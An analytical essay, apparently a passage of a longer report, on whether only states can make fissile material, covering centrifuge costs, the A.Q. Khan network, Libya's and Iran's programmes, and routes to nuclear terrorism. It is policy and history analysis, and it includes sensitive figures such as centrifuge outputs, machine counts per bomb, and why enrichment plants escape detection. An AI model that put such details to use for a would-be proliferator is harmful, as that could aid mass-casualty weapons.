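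Kemp's $20 million is about the price of a large house in an expensive city, and a tenth of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 estimate for the cheapest way to produce enough material for one bomb a year. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 1993 estimate covers a reactor and a reprocessing plant, while Kemp's covers a centrifuge plant, whose owner would still need natural uranium and a way to turn it into gas.

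Kemp's main evidence is the history of centrifuge programmes in twenty countries. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says he and his colleagues interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. Nextgov's *Expert* quotes his finding that fourteen countries got centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could now match. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, puts the number at thirteen and says they built their plants without outside help. On either count, most of the twenty countries acquired the tacit knowledge on their own.

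Kemp's explanation is that countries became more technically capable while the centrifuge stayed the same. The tools it requires were state of the art in the 1950s but ordinary by the 1970s and 1980s. Kemp had reached a similar view two years earlier, in an article that Wellerstein quotes in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012). Wellerstein agrees that technical controls alone cannot limit the spread of the bomb.

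Kemp also cites secret studies by the American and British governments. Estimates that Union Carbide gave the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s partly support him. The company grouped countries by how industrialized they were and estimated how long each group would need to develop centrifuges that could produce highly enriched uranium.

| Type of country (1960 examples) | 1960 estimate | 1964 estimate | 1964 estimate, with some knowledge of American work |
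|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial (Germany, Sweden) | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate (Israel, Brazil) | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial (Cuba, Egypt) | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

Union Carbide concluded that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build. But it raised its estimates after four more years of research on the machines, and it never thought the least industrial countries could build one alone. Kemp's claim about nearly all states therefore depends on how much those countries have developed since. The claim is plausible, but it generalizes from the countries that tried to the many that didn't.

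Kemp and Hymans disagree about how likely a country that tries to build a bomb is to succeed. Hymans attacks "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb is now so easy that many more states are bound to have it. Kemp accepts that a government must still know how to run a research programme, but he finds that only Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for lack of this ability. They differ partly because Kemp includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges and stopped there, while Hymans counts projects whose purpose was a bomb. It may well be that most countries could build a bomb, but that the ones that want to are unusually badly run.

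If Kemp is right, there are few nuclear states mostly because governments choose not to build the bomb. He thinks most governments value their trade and alliances more than a bomb, and that many regard giving up nuclear weapons as part of being a respectable country. He would keep export controls, which slow a programme and make the best machines harder to get, but he wants governments to work harder on the reasons states want weapons. Trade, alliances and respectability would matter little to a terrorist group. If the cost has fallen to $20 million and only politics holds states back, something other than cost or politics must be holding back non-state actors.

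### Whether the same evidence reaches private groups

Every programme Kemp studied was run by a government that could train engineers, buy machine tools openly, import or mine uranium, and keep a staff together through years of failure. His estimate of a few dozen workers and $20 million is for a plant whose builders already know what they are doing. It does not cover what a group would spend to gain that knowledge while hiding from the police.

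In *A Framework for Assessing Alternate Proliferation Pathways* (2018), Bevins, Laderman and colleagues complain that experts usually dismiss the idea of a group making its own fissile material because they reason from the history of states, which wanted arsenals. A group might want only one crude device, and could save money by ignoring safety, efficiency and the plant's long-term reliability. Bevins and colleagues therefore estimated a group's costs and construction times by halving those of ordinary facilities.

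They applied the model to the Islamic State as of January 2015, when it held territory in Iraq and Syria and had a reported budget of $2 billion a year. The model scored each way of obtaining and enriching uranium on how easily outsiders could detect it, its cost, and its technical feasibility. Apart from options that the local geography ruled out, they judged every one to be within the group's resources to some degree, so money was not the constraint.

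The scores only rank the options against one another. Bevins and colleagues do not estimate the group's chance of success, and they say it could fail even with the most attractive option. The model covers the work up to enriched uranium, but not turning it into metal or building a device. They also found no good way to measure how likely export controls and safeguards were to expose a group that obtained uranium from outside.

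The halving is the weakest part. Bevins and colleagues justify it by analogy with cheaper single-use rockets and shorter-lived tyres, and with an estimate that the Manhattan Project did eighteen years of peacetime work in four. But an enrichment plant has to keep working until it has made enough material, even for one bomb, and the Manhattan Project's own centrifuges broke down too soon to be useful. The project also saved time by spending enormous amounts of money, so it is poor support for a plan that cuts both time and cost.

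Their example, the Islamic State, was also about as close to a state as a group can get. It governed cities and could draw on local industry, which most groups cannot do. Its enemies were already trying to take its territory in 2015, and it lost the last of that territory in March 2019. Even with the halving, the steps that Bevins and colleagues work through in detail take several years. The study gives good reason to reject the claim that no group could afford to make bomb material, but it does not show that a group could succeed in making it.

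### Hiding a plant, and the people in it

Governments could once count on seeing an enrichment plant, but centrifuge plants are much harder to detect. A diffusion plant has hundreds or thousands of large compressors and, by Wood and colleagues' figures, uses about 10,000 watts per square metre of floor. A centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly the same as a food services business. A centrifuge hall of a thousand square metres would therefore need only 160 kilowatts, which is consistent with Kemp's diesel generator. Infrared cameras can't pick out the plant because it is no warmer than the buildings around it. Most of the gas in its pipes is below atmospheric pressure, so very little leaks. Inspectors would have to be within a few kilometres to detect what does escape, so they would already need to know where to look.

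This weakens the claim that outsiders can detect the production of fissile material, a test the material seemed to pass easily. People and purchases can still reveal a programme. Iran began its centrifuge programme in secret in 1987 and kept it hidden for more than fifteen years, until non-government sources revealed it in August 2002. Iran, however, had the advantage of hiding the programme in a country it governed.

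Iran also shows how long the work can take. It received its first blueprints and components from Khan's suppliers in 1987 and began testing its first complete cascade, of 164 machines, in April 2006. That took nineteen years, including about two when it had suspended enrichment during negotiations, even though the government had oil money, universities and a foreign design. Union Carbide's figure of five to nine years may be closer to what a competent country needs. A group might not be able to stay in one place and out of trouble for even five years.

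A group without territory would have to make fissile material in a country whose police want to stop it. United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, requires every state to make private work on nuclear weapons a crime, though Wood and colleagues note that poorer countries struggle to enforce such rules. A government with a power reactor can say that its centrifuge hall is for making its own fuel, but a private group has no such excuse, and any engineer it recruits, supplier, landlord or neighbour might report it. A group that seizes territory can ignore the local police, but it gives its enemies an area to bomb. The remaining possibility is that a government protects the group, in which case a state has helped to make the material.

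### Lasers and 3D printing

A better machine could change this by reducing the number of people or years needed. Laser enrichment has been a candidate for decades, but its record is discouraging. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the United States Enrichment Corporation, which the American government had created, gave up on the country's own laser programme in 1999, after twenty-seven years and more than $2 billion. It then worked with Silex, an Australian firm with a different laser process, but decided in 2003 that this was also too expensive. General Electric bought the rights in 2006.

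No small group is going to succeed where that programme failed, but the danger is that one will wait for someone else to succeed. Bevins and colleagues expect laser methods to become much more attractive to private groups once states have made them work. The centrifuge spread in a similar way. Physicists needed decades to make one that could enrich uranium reliably, and other countries then copied or reinvented it with far less effort.

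Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds a part layer by layer from a digital file. Bevins and colleagues list it among several trends that have weakened the old chokepoints, along with powerful computers, global trade and the open exchange of information. It could matter most for tacit knowledge, because if a file can replace some of a machinist's skill, people can copy and send that part of the skill. The group would still need uranium, suitable materials and people who could keep a cascade running.

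### What a group would still lack

Several programmes had most of what they needed to build a bomb but failed or stopped because they lacked the rest. Libya had oil money, its own territory and centrifuge parts from Khan, but by Kemp's account it lacked the institutions to use them. Yugoslavia had decades to work and a government that wanted the bomb, but it lacked the organisation to build one. The Islamic State had more than a hundred times the money Kemp's plant would cost, but it held its territory for only a few years. Sweden and Italy could have continued their programmes but decided not to.

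These cases suggest that cost was a sufficient barrier in the 1940s but stopped being one sometime between the 1960s and the 1980s, at least for states and the richest groups. A group would now need a skilled, well-managed team and probably five years or more in a place no hostile government can reach. A state can provide each of these more easily, and no group is known to have had them all. The premise that only states can make fissile material therefore looks safe for now, but it depends less on the physics of uranium than on governments continuing to police their own territory. If a government sheltered such a group or lost control of a region for a decade, the barrier could weaken without any advance in technology.

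## The A.Q. Khan network

A buyer with money but few engineers may not need to develop a centrifuge if somebody will sell one. From the 1980s until 2003, A.Q. Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, and a loose group of businessmen sold centrifuge designs and parts to other countries, and by the end they were selling a whole plant. This network was better placed than anyone else to spread the ability to make fissile material beyond governments.

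### The drawings and the suppliers

Khan had worked for FDO, a Dutch laboratory that was a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that he gained access to classified centrifuge designs in 1974. According to a veteran of the programme, he saw a lot of data on one German machine because the Dutch partner was rushing to set it up. He left for Pakistan in 1975. The original drawings stayed in place after they were copied, as model weights do when someone steals a copy.

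Pakistan built two machines from these designs. The P-1 has an aluminium rotor, and *Proliferation Rings* (Braun and Chyba, 2004) puts its output at two to three SWU a year. The P-2 has a rotor of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so it can spin faster and do about twice as much work. A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes roughly 5,000 SWU, so a country needs about 2,000 P-1s or 1,000 P-2s running for a year to produce it.

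Khan also brought home a list of companies that supplied components. Pakistan bought what it needed through embassies, front companies, false end users and Pakistanis living abroad (Mian 2007, *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*). Henk Slebos, a Dutch supplier and lifelong friend of Khan's, claimed to have worked with "maybe even 1,000" European companies. Many manufacturers reasoned that if they refused an order, somebody else would take it.

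None of this was very secret. The *Washington Post* named Khan in 1979, and in April of that year the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over the enrichment plant. Nine months later the United States offered to restore the aid because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. By the early 1990s Western intelligence agencies estimated Pakistan's enrichment capacity at 9,000 to 15,000 SWU a year, enough for two or three bombs.

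### From buying to selling

Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe how Khan slowly expanded from importing for Pakistan to exporting for profit, which also gave his suppliers more business. They think he also wanted to help Muslim countries and resented Western controls. In the late 1980s he published technical articles that may have doubled as advertisements.

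Iran became Khan's first major customer in 1987. In 1994 and 1995 his associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, sold Iran two containers of surplus Pakistani centrifuge equipment for $3 million. The network's exports to Iran in those years included 500 P-1 centrifuges, some of which Pakistan had retired from its own plant. Together the 500 centrifuges could have made about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium a year.

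Khan approached Iraq in late 1990, shortly after Saddam Hussein seized Kuwait and the United Nations imposed an embargo. He offered help with centrifuges and weapon design. Iraqi officials suspected a sting, since Pakistan was an American ally, and asked for a sample of what he could provide. They later told UN inspectors that they never received anything. Iraq needed Khan less than most countries did, because German engineers had already given it blueprints, including a nearly complete set for one of Urenco's advanced centrifuges.

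North Korea seems to have provided missiles in exchange for centrifuge technology. Braun and Chyba cite unnamed officials who date the relationship to 1993, when Pakistan was seeking plans for North Korea's Nodong missile. Pakistan tested its own version in April 1998, and Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and components that year. Pakistan was short of hard currency, while North Korea had frozen its plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States and wanted another route to a bomb. Khan reportedly admitted to sending a few assembled centrifuges and a shopping list of equipment for making thousands more.

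### A factory spread over thirteen countries

Libya's order was much larger than the others. Libya wanted 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, each with roughly a hundred different components, so the network had to find about a million parts. It decided to have most of them made outside Pakistan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists thirteen countries where companies or individuals made or shipped equipment for Libya, among them Germany, Switzerland, Japan and South Korea.

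Investigators identified about half a dozen important workshops. Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia made stationary aluminium parts, about 15 percent of the total. Workshops in Turkey assembled motors, power supplies and magnets. Tradefin, a South African company, built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it off again. Finished parts went to Dubai under false papers, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network* (2005), Scomi said it had sent four shipments worth $3.4 million without knowing they were going to Libya, and that centrifuges have many ordinary uses.

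That last excuse points to a weakness in export controls, because a motor or an aluminium casing, unlike highly enriched uranium, has many innocent uses. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries that coordinate their controls, kept lists of sensitive goods, but a buyer could order something just below the listed specification. Malaysia was outside the group and had weak export laws. South Africa and Turkey were members but did not enforce the rules properly, and other members shipped goods to them with almost no check on their final use. Dubai's free zone had few meaningful controls. Perkovich (2006), in *Cracking the Arms Race*, concludes from a book on the network that nuclear proliferation can occur without breaking international criminal law.

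Perkovich writes in *Inside the A.Q. Khan Network* (2006), drawing on interviews by the journalist Steve Coll, that most of the central suppliers were prosperous Westerners who wanted money. Daniel Geiges, a Swiss engineer in South Africa who faced charges over the Libyan order, told Coll that he had been three years from retirement and feared becoming unemployable if he reported it. He had also calculated that the P-1 cascade would make material for about one bomb a year, so the customer would need two hundred years to catch up with Israel.

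Peter Griffin, a British businessman who had long supplied Pakistan, told customs investigators that the world would be safer if everybody had "a big stick" than if only a couple of people did. Griffin, who profited from equalization between states, was making Gallois's case for it. Mian quotes a Bush administration official who disliked the idea but agreed about the effect, calling the bomb "a real equalizer" for a small country with no hope of matching the American military.

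### What Libya got for its money

Libya is the best test of what the network could do for a buyer, because it later opened its programme to inspectors. It had oil money and 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate, bought from Niger between 1978 and 1981. At five and a half tonnes of natural uranium per bomb, that would have been enough for more than 300 bombs.

Libya lacked skilled people. When Khan first offered centrifuge technology, in January 1984, a senior Libyan official turned him down because the scientific and industrial demands were beyond the country. A foreign expert worked on centrifuges with Libyan technicians until 1992 without getting one to run. Libya bought P-1 drawings and some components from Khan in 1991 and decided they were not worth what it had paid. UN sanctions interrupted the deal the following year, and much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai.

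Libya returned to the network in 1995. Braun and Chyba report an estimate that Libya's purchases earned the network about $100 million, though they also mention a CIA assessment that put one package at $60 million. In return, Libya was to get a ready-made plant that could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs a year. That output is consistent with 10,000 P-2 centrifuges at about five SWU each, or 50,000 SWU in total. The table compares what Libya sought with what it received, based mostly on evidence from the IAEA, which calls the two centrifuge models L-1 and L-2.

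| Item | Sought | Received | State of the work by late 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 centrifuges | A pilot plant | 20 assembled machines, parts for 200 more | One machine tested successfully in 2000; no complete cascade |
| P-2 centrifuges | 10,000 | Two samples and many components, but no rotating parts for the main order | None running |
| Uranium hexafluoride | 20 tonnes discussed | About 2 tonnes | No use in tests, according to Libya |
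| Machine shop | A workshop to make parts | Equipment, mostly from or through Spain and Italy | Still in boxes |
| Weapon design | Not known | Drawings and manufacturing instructions | No sign of any work on it |

Libya received the weapon documents in late 2001 or early 2002 and later handed them over in plastic bags from an Islamabad dry cleaner. They appear to describe a Chinese warhead of about 500 kilograms, and they include handwritten notes in English from lectures by Chinese weapons experts. China had apparently given the information to Pakistan in the early 1980s. So a third country now had a tested design, but the IAEA judged that Libya could not have made the components.

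Albright and Hinderstein think that Libya could have assembled the plant in four or five years if the network had survived. That seems optimistic. Libya received twenty assembled P-1s and still took about three years to run one successfully. Libya's two tonnes of hexafluoride contained about 1.35 tonnes of uranium, a quarter of the natural uranium needed for one bomb, and it could not make more of the gas from its ore. It also had no P-2 rotors, which Tradefin had tried and failed to make. The network could buy or make parts that resembled ordinary engineering, but it had trouble with the rotors, which did not. The machine shop might have solved this in time if Libya could find people to run it.

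In October 2003 the authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya, to the Italian port of Taranto and found parts for several thousand P-2 centrifuges. The CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory, according to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, and spy satellites had tracked the cargo to Dubai, where somebody relabelled it "used machinery". The search missed centrifuge parts from Turkey that were also on board, and nobody noticed them until the ship reached Tripoli the following March.

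On 19 December 2003 Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme. The October seizure probably hurried this decision more than it caused it. Muammar Qaddafi's government had spent years negotiating an end to sanctions, and it had approached Britain in March, at the start of the Iraq war. But after the seizure it could no longer plausibly deny the programme, and its main supplier was about to shut down.

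### Whether Khan was selling for Pakistan

If Khan acted alone, a private person came close to selling a government the means to make fissile material, but if he acted for Pakistan, the case is closer to ordinary dealing between states. Khan confessed in February 2004 and said he alone was responsible. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day and denied that the government had any part in the sales. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest but let no foreign investigator question him in person. Khan later changed his account, saying he either had authorisation or had not taken an active part.

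Many experts found the official story hard to believe. Paul Leventhal of the Nuclear Control Institute found it almost incredible that the military leadership had not known. The International Institute for Strategic Studies study that Mian reviewed concluded that Khan was both a government representative and an independent businessman, "in varying degrees according to the circumstances". Mian suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have preferred not to ask, so they could deny everything if Washington confronted them.

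Albright later took a similar position. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary, he thought the transfers to North Korea had support from higher up, while those to Libya and most of those to Iran did not. This is plausible, because Pakistan's armed forces got a missile from the North Korean deal but had no obvious reason to back the Libyan one if the money went to Khan and his partners. Even so, the private part of the business depended heavily on the state. Khan ran a government laboratory and sold machines from a government plant, and governments protected him by blocking investigations for almost two decades. A private dealer without these advantages would have had much less to sell.

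### Rings or hubs

Braun and Chyba saw the network as an early sign that countries seeking the bomb could supply one another. Export controls are based on the assumption that such countries must buy from advanced industrial states, which can refuse. Pakistan and North Korea had instead swapped centrifuges for missiles. Braun and Chyba called such arrangements "proliferation rings". As the members learned to make more for themselves, they could fill the gaps in one another's programmes and would no longer need the old suppliers. Export controls would eventually become irrelevant, and the only remaining policy would be to persuade countries not to want the bomb.

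In *Ringing in Proliferation*, Montgomery (2005) answers that the nuclear trade looked more like a wheel, with a hub connected to each customer and few connections between customers. He explains this by tacit knowledge. A country that can't get its centrifuges to work gains little from another country with the same problem, so everyone has to deal with the supplier whose machines run. This makes the trade fragile, because removing the hub cuts off all the customers at once. In a passage quoted by the academic blog Duck of Minerva, Montgomery argues for combining pressure on the hubs with incentives suited to each buyer, instead of demanding regime change. In *Arms Supply and Proliferation Networks*, Kinsella and Montgomery later contrasted this pattern with the missile trade, where connections are denser and run in both directions.

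The Libyan evidence mostly supports Montgomery. Suppliers in thirteen countries took part, but the IAEA found that the centrifuge know-how came from a single source. The best evidence for a ring is uranium gas that Libya received in 2001. Braun and Chyba cite a newspaper report that North Korea sent 1.7 tonnes of it that February, which would mean that one of Khan's customers was supplying another. An IAEA official told the Arms Control Association in 2004 that the agency had uncorroborated information about this but no proof, and in 2008 it still could not confirm where the gas came from.

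Iraq is a problem for both accounts. The engineers who helped it came from a German company, so neither a ring of developing countries nor pressure on Pakistan would have mattered. Removing a hub also works only if another cannot easily replace it, and in the 1980s Western Europe had plenty of people who understood centrifuges.

### How much the buyers gained

Montgomery found that Iran, North Korea and Libya had not significantly shortened their development times, even with the network's help. Albright and Hinderstein, writing in the same year, thought it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. If almost any state can build a basic centrifuge unaided, as Kemp argues, Khan's help was useful but not essential.

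Iran is the hardest case to judge because nobody knows how long it would have taken alone. It took nineteen years to get from its first blueprints to its first complete cascade, which suggests that Khan did not save it much time, but it may also have failed without him. Iran built its large enrichment industry on a design that began at Urenco.

Of the three, only North Korea has since built a bomb, and Libya gained nothing it could use. North Korea did not need Khan for its first material. By the CIA's published estimate, it had extracted enough plutonium for at least two weapons before the 1994 agreement, using reactors based on a 1950s British type and built from the open technical literature. Khan gave it a head start on enriching uranium. In 2004 China still doubted that North Korea had an enrichment programme, but in 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of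 centrifuges.

### What was for sale, and who bought it

The network sold the means of making fissile material, but there is no confirmed case of it selling the material itself in a form that could go into a bomb. The closest it came was selling contaminated equipment. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces in Iran and Libya and found particles of highly enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment, and both countries said the particles came from the foreign seller. In 2005 Pakistan sent the agency some centrifuge components for comparison, and the analysis supported Libya's explanation. Investigators could therefore use a few particles to help trace second-hand machines, even though shiploads of parts had crossed several borders unnoticed.

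Every confirmed customer was a state. Albright and Hinderstein report suspicions that Khan or his associates offered help to al-Qaeda, partly because he visited Afghanistan, and other Pakistani scientists did meet its leaders, but no evidence has emerged that the network sold enrichment equipment to any group. Khan or his protectors may have had scruples about such a sale, but a simpler explanation is that a group unable to build a centrifuge plant could not have operated one it bought. The network's best product was a plant of several thousand centrifuges, which needed uranium gas, trained operators and years of undisturbed running. Even Libya, with a national budget and its own territory, could not use it.

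The network did weaken the barrier, but mainly for states. It made designs and suppliers available to governments that Western exporters would have refused, and it showed that private workshops could make many of the parts. The premise that only states can make fissile material still holds, but much of the equipment no longer has to come from a state. The drawings are harder to bring back under control because, as the IAEA noted, much of the network's sensitive information, including material on weapon design, was in electronic form and therefore easy to spread. Some members had weapons documents that were more up to date than a related document inspectors found in Iran.

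### Closing the gaps

In April 2004, two months after Khan's confession, the Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires all UN members, then 191, to outlaw private work on nuclear weapons and maintain effective export controls. Membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group had been voluntary and limited, so a network could work from a country outside it. The resolution closed that gap in principle by binding every UN member. But poorer countries struggle to enforce it, and some developing countries objected that such obligations should come from a treaty they had negotiated, not from the Security Council.

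The Proliferation Security Initiative targets goods in transit. President George W. Bush announced it in May 2003, before the network became public, as an agreement among eleven countries to stop and search ships and aircraft suspected of carrying banned weapons or technology. Albright and Hinderstein credit it with the *BBC China* seizure. The initiative consists of joint activities, with no organisation or budget of its own, and it depends on somebody knowing which ship to stop. Searches can miss goods even with an agent in one of the factories, as happened with the Turkish parts that sailed on to Tripoli.

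In May 2004 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to adopt "catch-all" rules, which let a government block an unlisted export if it might be intended for a weapons programme. Members already told one another when they refused a sale, but not when they approved one, and the IAEA did not routinely hear about either. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, wanted a binding treaty on export controls. Albright and Hinderstein thought the idea deserved study, since under such a treaty an inspectorate could check whether declared sales were genuine.

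Fifteen years after Libya's disclosures, CNAS's *7 Things America Can Do to Counter International Nuclear Threats* (2019) called the effort to close the gaps Khan had used "woefully lagging". No other private seller of complete enrichment plants has become publicly known since 2004. This is encouraging, but Khan's network had exported for more than a decade before American intelligence even partly penetrated it, around 2000. Albright and Hinderstein warned that leftover copies of the centrifuge designs and manufacturing manuals, which are easy to duplicate and hide, might form the core of a future network. Such a network would also need someone in Tahir's role, workshops of its own, and a customer able to run what it sold.

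## Nuclear terrorism and material already made

Khan's customers bought centrifuges because nobody would sell them finished bomb material. A group that obtained such material could skip production. So even if only states can make fissile material, others may still be able to get it, depending on how carefully governments secure it.

### Routes around production

A group could steal the material, buy it, receive it as a gift from a government, or seize it when a government collapses.

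A thief needs a building with enough material in it, and either a way past the guards or help from someone who works there. In November 2007 armed men broke into Pelindaba, where South Africa keeps uranium from the bombs it dismantled. They shot an employee and left with nothing. In July 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at the Y-12 site in Tennessee and reached the wall of the building where the United States stores much of its highly enriched uranium. Insiders have managed to steal material. In 1992 Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at a Russian institute, took home about one and a half kilograms of highly enriched uranium over several months. The institute didn't notice, and the police caught him by luck.

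A buyer needs a seller who has genuine material, has enough of it and isn't an undercover police officer. Sellers also have trouble finding buyers. In December 1994, police in Prague seized about 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, probably stolen from a Russian research institute. According to *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, the smugglers brought it in by train and hid it for about six months while they looked for a customer, and then someone tipped off the police.

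A government that gave a group a bomb would have to trust the group to use it as agreed, and would risk retaliation if anyone traced the bomb back to it. To benefit from a state's collapse, a group has to be near the stored material when the guards leave, and reach it before another government does. The break-up of the Soviet Union left about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in a factory in Kazakhstan. The Kazakh government told the United States, which flew the uranium to Tennessee in 1994.

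Robert Litwak points out in the Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* that each of these routes depends on something a state does or neglects to do. This is reassuring because it gives governments a finite number of places to protect. But while the physics and industry required to produce fissile material are a barrier even without guards, the barrier around finished material is only as strong as the security at the worst-guarded site with enough for a weapon.

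### How much there is to guard

The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates the world's stocks each year. The table gives its figures, in tonnes, for the start of 2025, from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Safeguards are the accounts and inspections that let outsiders check what a state does with its material.

| Material | Total | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Under international safeguards or monitoring |
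|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium | 1,240 | 1,100 | 140 | About 8 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 430 | 165 |

This is well over 100,000 of the IAEA's significant quantities, so a thief would need only a tiny fraction of the total. Less than one percent of the highly enriched uranium is under international safeguards, but the rest is not necessarily easy to steal, because safeguards are meant to catch governments that cheat. Guards, locks and vetted staff protect the material against thieves. Each government provides these for itself, and governments usually protect warheads more carefully than research reactors.

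The number of countries to worry about has fallen. In 2006 Bunn and Wier counted more than forty with some highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, spread over hundreds of buildings with security "ranging from excellent to appalling". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, counts only countries with at least a kilogram, and its total fell from 32 in 2012 to 22 in 2023. Many of the countries no longer counted sent their material back to the United States or Russia.

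The total is proving harder to reduce. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium, and offered the plutonium to industry instead. In October 2025 Russia formally withdrew from an agreement with the United States that required each country to dispose of plutonium from its weapons programme. France says it will make new weapons, as necessary, from material it recovered when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s.

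### What the police have found

Countries report lost, stolen and smuggled material to an IAEA database, which held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). That total is a poor measure of the risk of a nuclear bomb, because only 14 percent of the incidents involved nuclear material of any kind. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry, hospitals and laboratories, which could be used in a dirty bomb but not a nuclear one. The IAEA thinks 359 incidents were probably connected to trafficking or malicious use, and it could not determine the intent behind about a quarter of all incidents.

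Material is easier to steal in transit than in storage. Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reports that almost 55 percent of the 730 thefts and attempted thefts took place during authorised transport, as did nearly 70 percent of those in the past decade.

Seizures of material that could go into a bomb are rare and small. Most involved grams, and the last one of a kilogram or more was in 1994. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Illicit Trafficking* reports nearly twenty known cases involving almost twenty kilograms in total, 98 percent of it highly enriched uranium. That total is less than one significant quantity.

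Seizures only reveal the smugglers who got caught, though. Bunn and Wier asked how many other thefts had gone undetected, and the IAEA admits that it does not know how many sales succeeded. Most traffickers it hears about are opportunists with little money or skill, but in the past decade a few have looked better organised. There has also been demand. *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn and Wier, 2005) describes a Russian court case in which a businessman had offered $750,000 for stolen weapons-grade plutonium and made contact with residents of Sarov, the closed city that houses one of Russia's main weapons laboratories. The record is consistent with either a market that hardly exists or a very small one run by competent people.

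### Iran's uranium since June 2025

The largest known quantity of highly enriched uranium that inspectors have lost track of is in Iran. Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. At that level, almost all the enrichment work for a bomb is done. The UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025) puts the stock at more than ten significant quantities, each roughly enough for a bomb. Somebody could therefore take enough for a bomb by removing about 42 kilograms, or a tenth of the stock.

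The IAEA had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. In a restricted report of 13 November 2026, it said it still could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms, or of 8.6 tonnes of less enriched uranium, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they have had no access to other facilities. Also in September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years.

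In March 2026 Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, estimated that just over 200 kilograms of the uranium, enough for around five weapons, were underground at Isfahan, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026). A second war with Israel and the United States had begun on 28 February. Officials were increasingly worried that Iran had moved the stock, and President Trump was considering sending special forces to seize it. In June Grossi said the "widespread impression" was that it had stayed near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Isfahan also has an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

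The IAEA says it cannot rule out that someone has diverted some of the material. It lacks the information to tell, and no public evidence suggests that an armed group has any of it. The Iranian government presumably guards the uranium closely, since it is among the country's most valuable possessions. But Iran now meets several of the conditions for losing material. Its government is at war and has a large stock that outsiders cannot count, and a few people know where it is. However, the US State Department is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which gives insiders a safer way to make money than selling uranium.

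### Whether a group could use it

Bunn and Wier argue that a capable, well-organised group with enough material might be able to make a crude bomb, even without a state's help. They rely on published physics and the conclusions of several government studies. The head of security at Russia's atomic energy agency had said it was "absolutely impossible" for terrorists to make a bomb even if they had the material. Bunn and Wier give him the same answer as Kamp, that the hardest part is getting the material.

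Their own claim is fairly modest. They call a nuclear attack one of the hardest things a terrorist group could attempt, and conclude only that there are "few grounds for confidence" that a highly capable group with the material would fail, without giving a probability. A government can reasonably act on that conclusion by securing the material, because it would be reckless to rely on thieves being incompetent. The conclusion is much less useful for estimating how likely an attack is, which also depends on whether such a group exists and whether it gets the material.

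### Mueller's twenty hurdles

The political scientist John Mueller called the chance of terrorists getting an atomic bomb "vanishingly small" in a Chicago talk quoted in Reason's *Who's Still Afraid of Osama?* He argues that if a bomb or the material for one were easy to get, some would already have gone missing. He also doubts that a stolen warhead would be much use, because warheads deteriorate without careful upkeep.

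Mueller (2009), in *Atomic obsession*, breaks the job into about twenty hurdles, all of which a group has to clear. Many involve finding the right people, including corrupt insiders who stay loyal, a seller who isn't part of a police trap, smugglers who resist the reward money, and experts who can disappear from their jobs for months without anyone asking where they went. If the group has an even chance at each of twenty hurdles, which Mueller regards as generous to the terrorists, its chance of clearing them all is about one in a million. If the chance at each is one in three, the result is about one in 3.5 billion.

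More attempts would improve the odds only slightly. If each of a hundred separate attempts had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance that any would succeed would be about one in 10,000.

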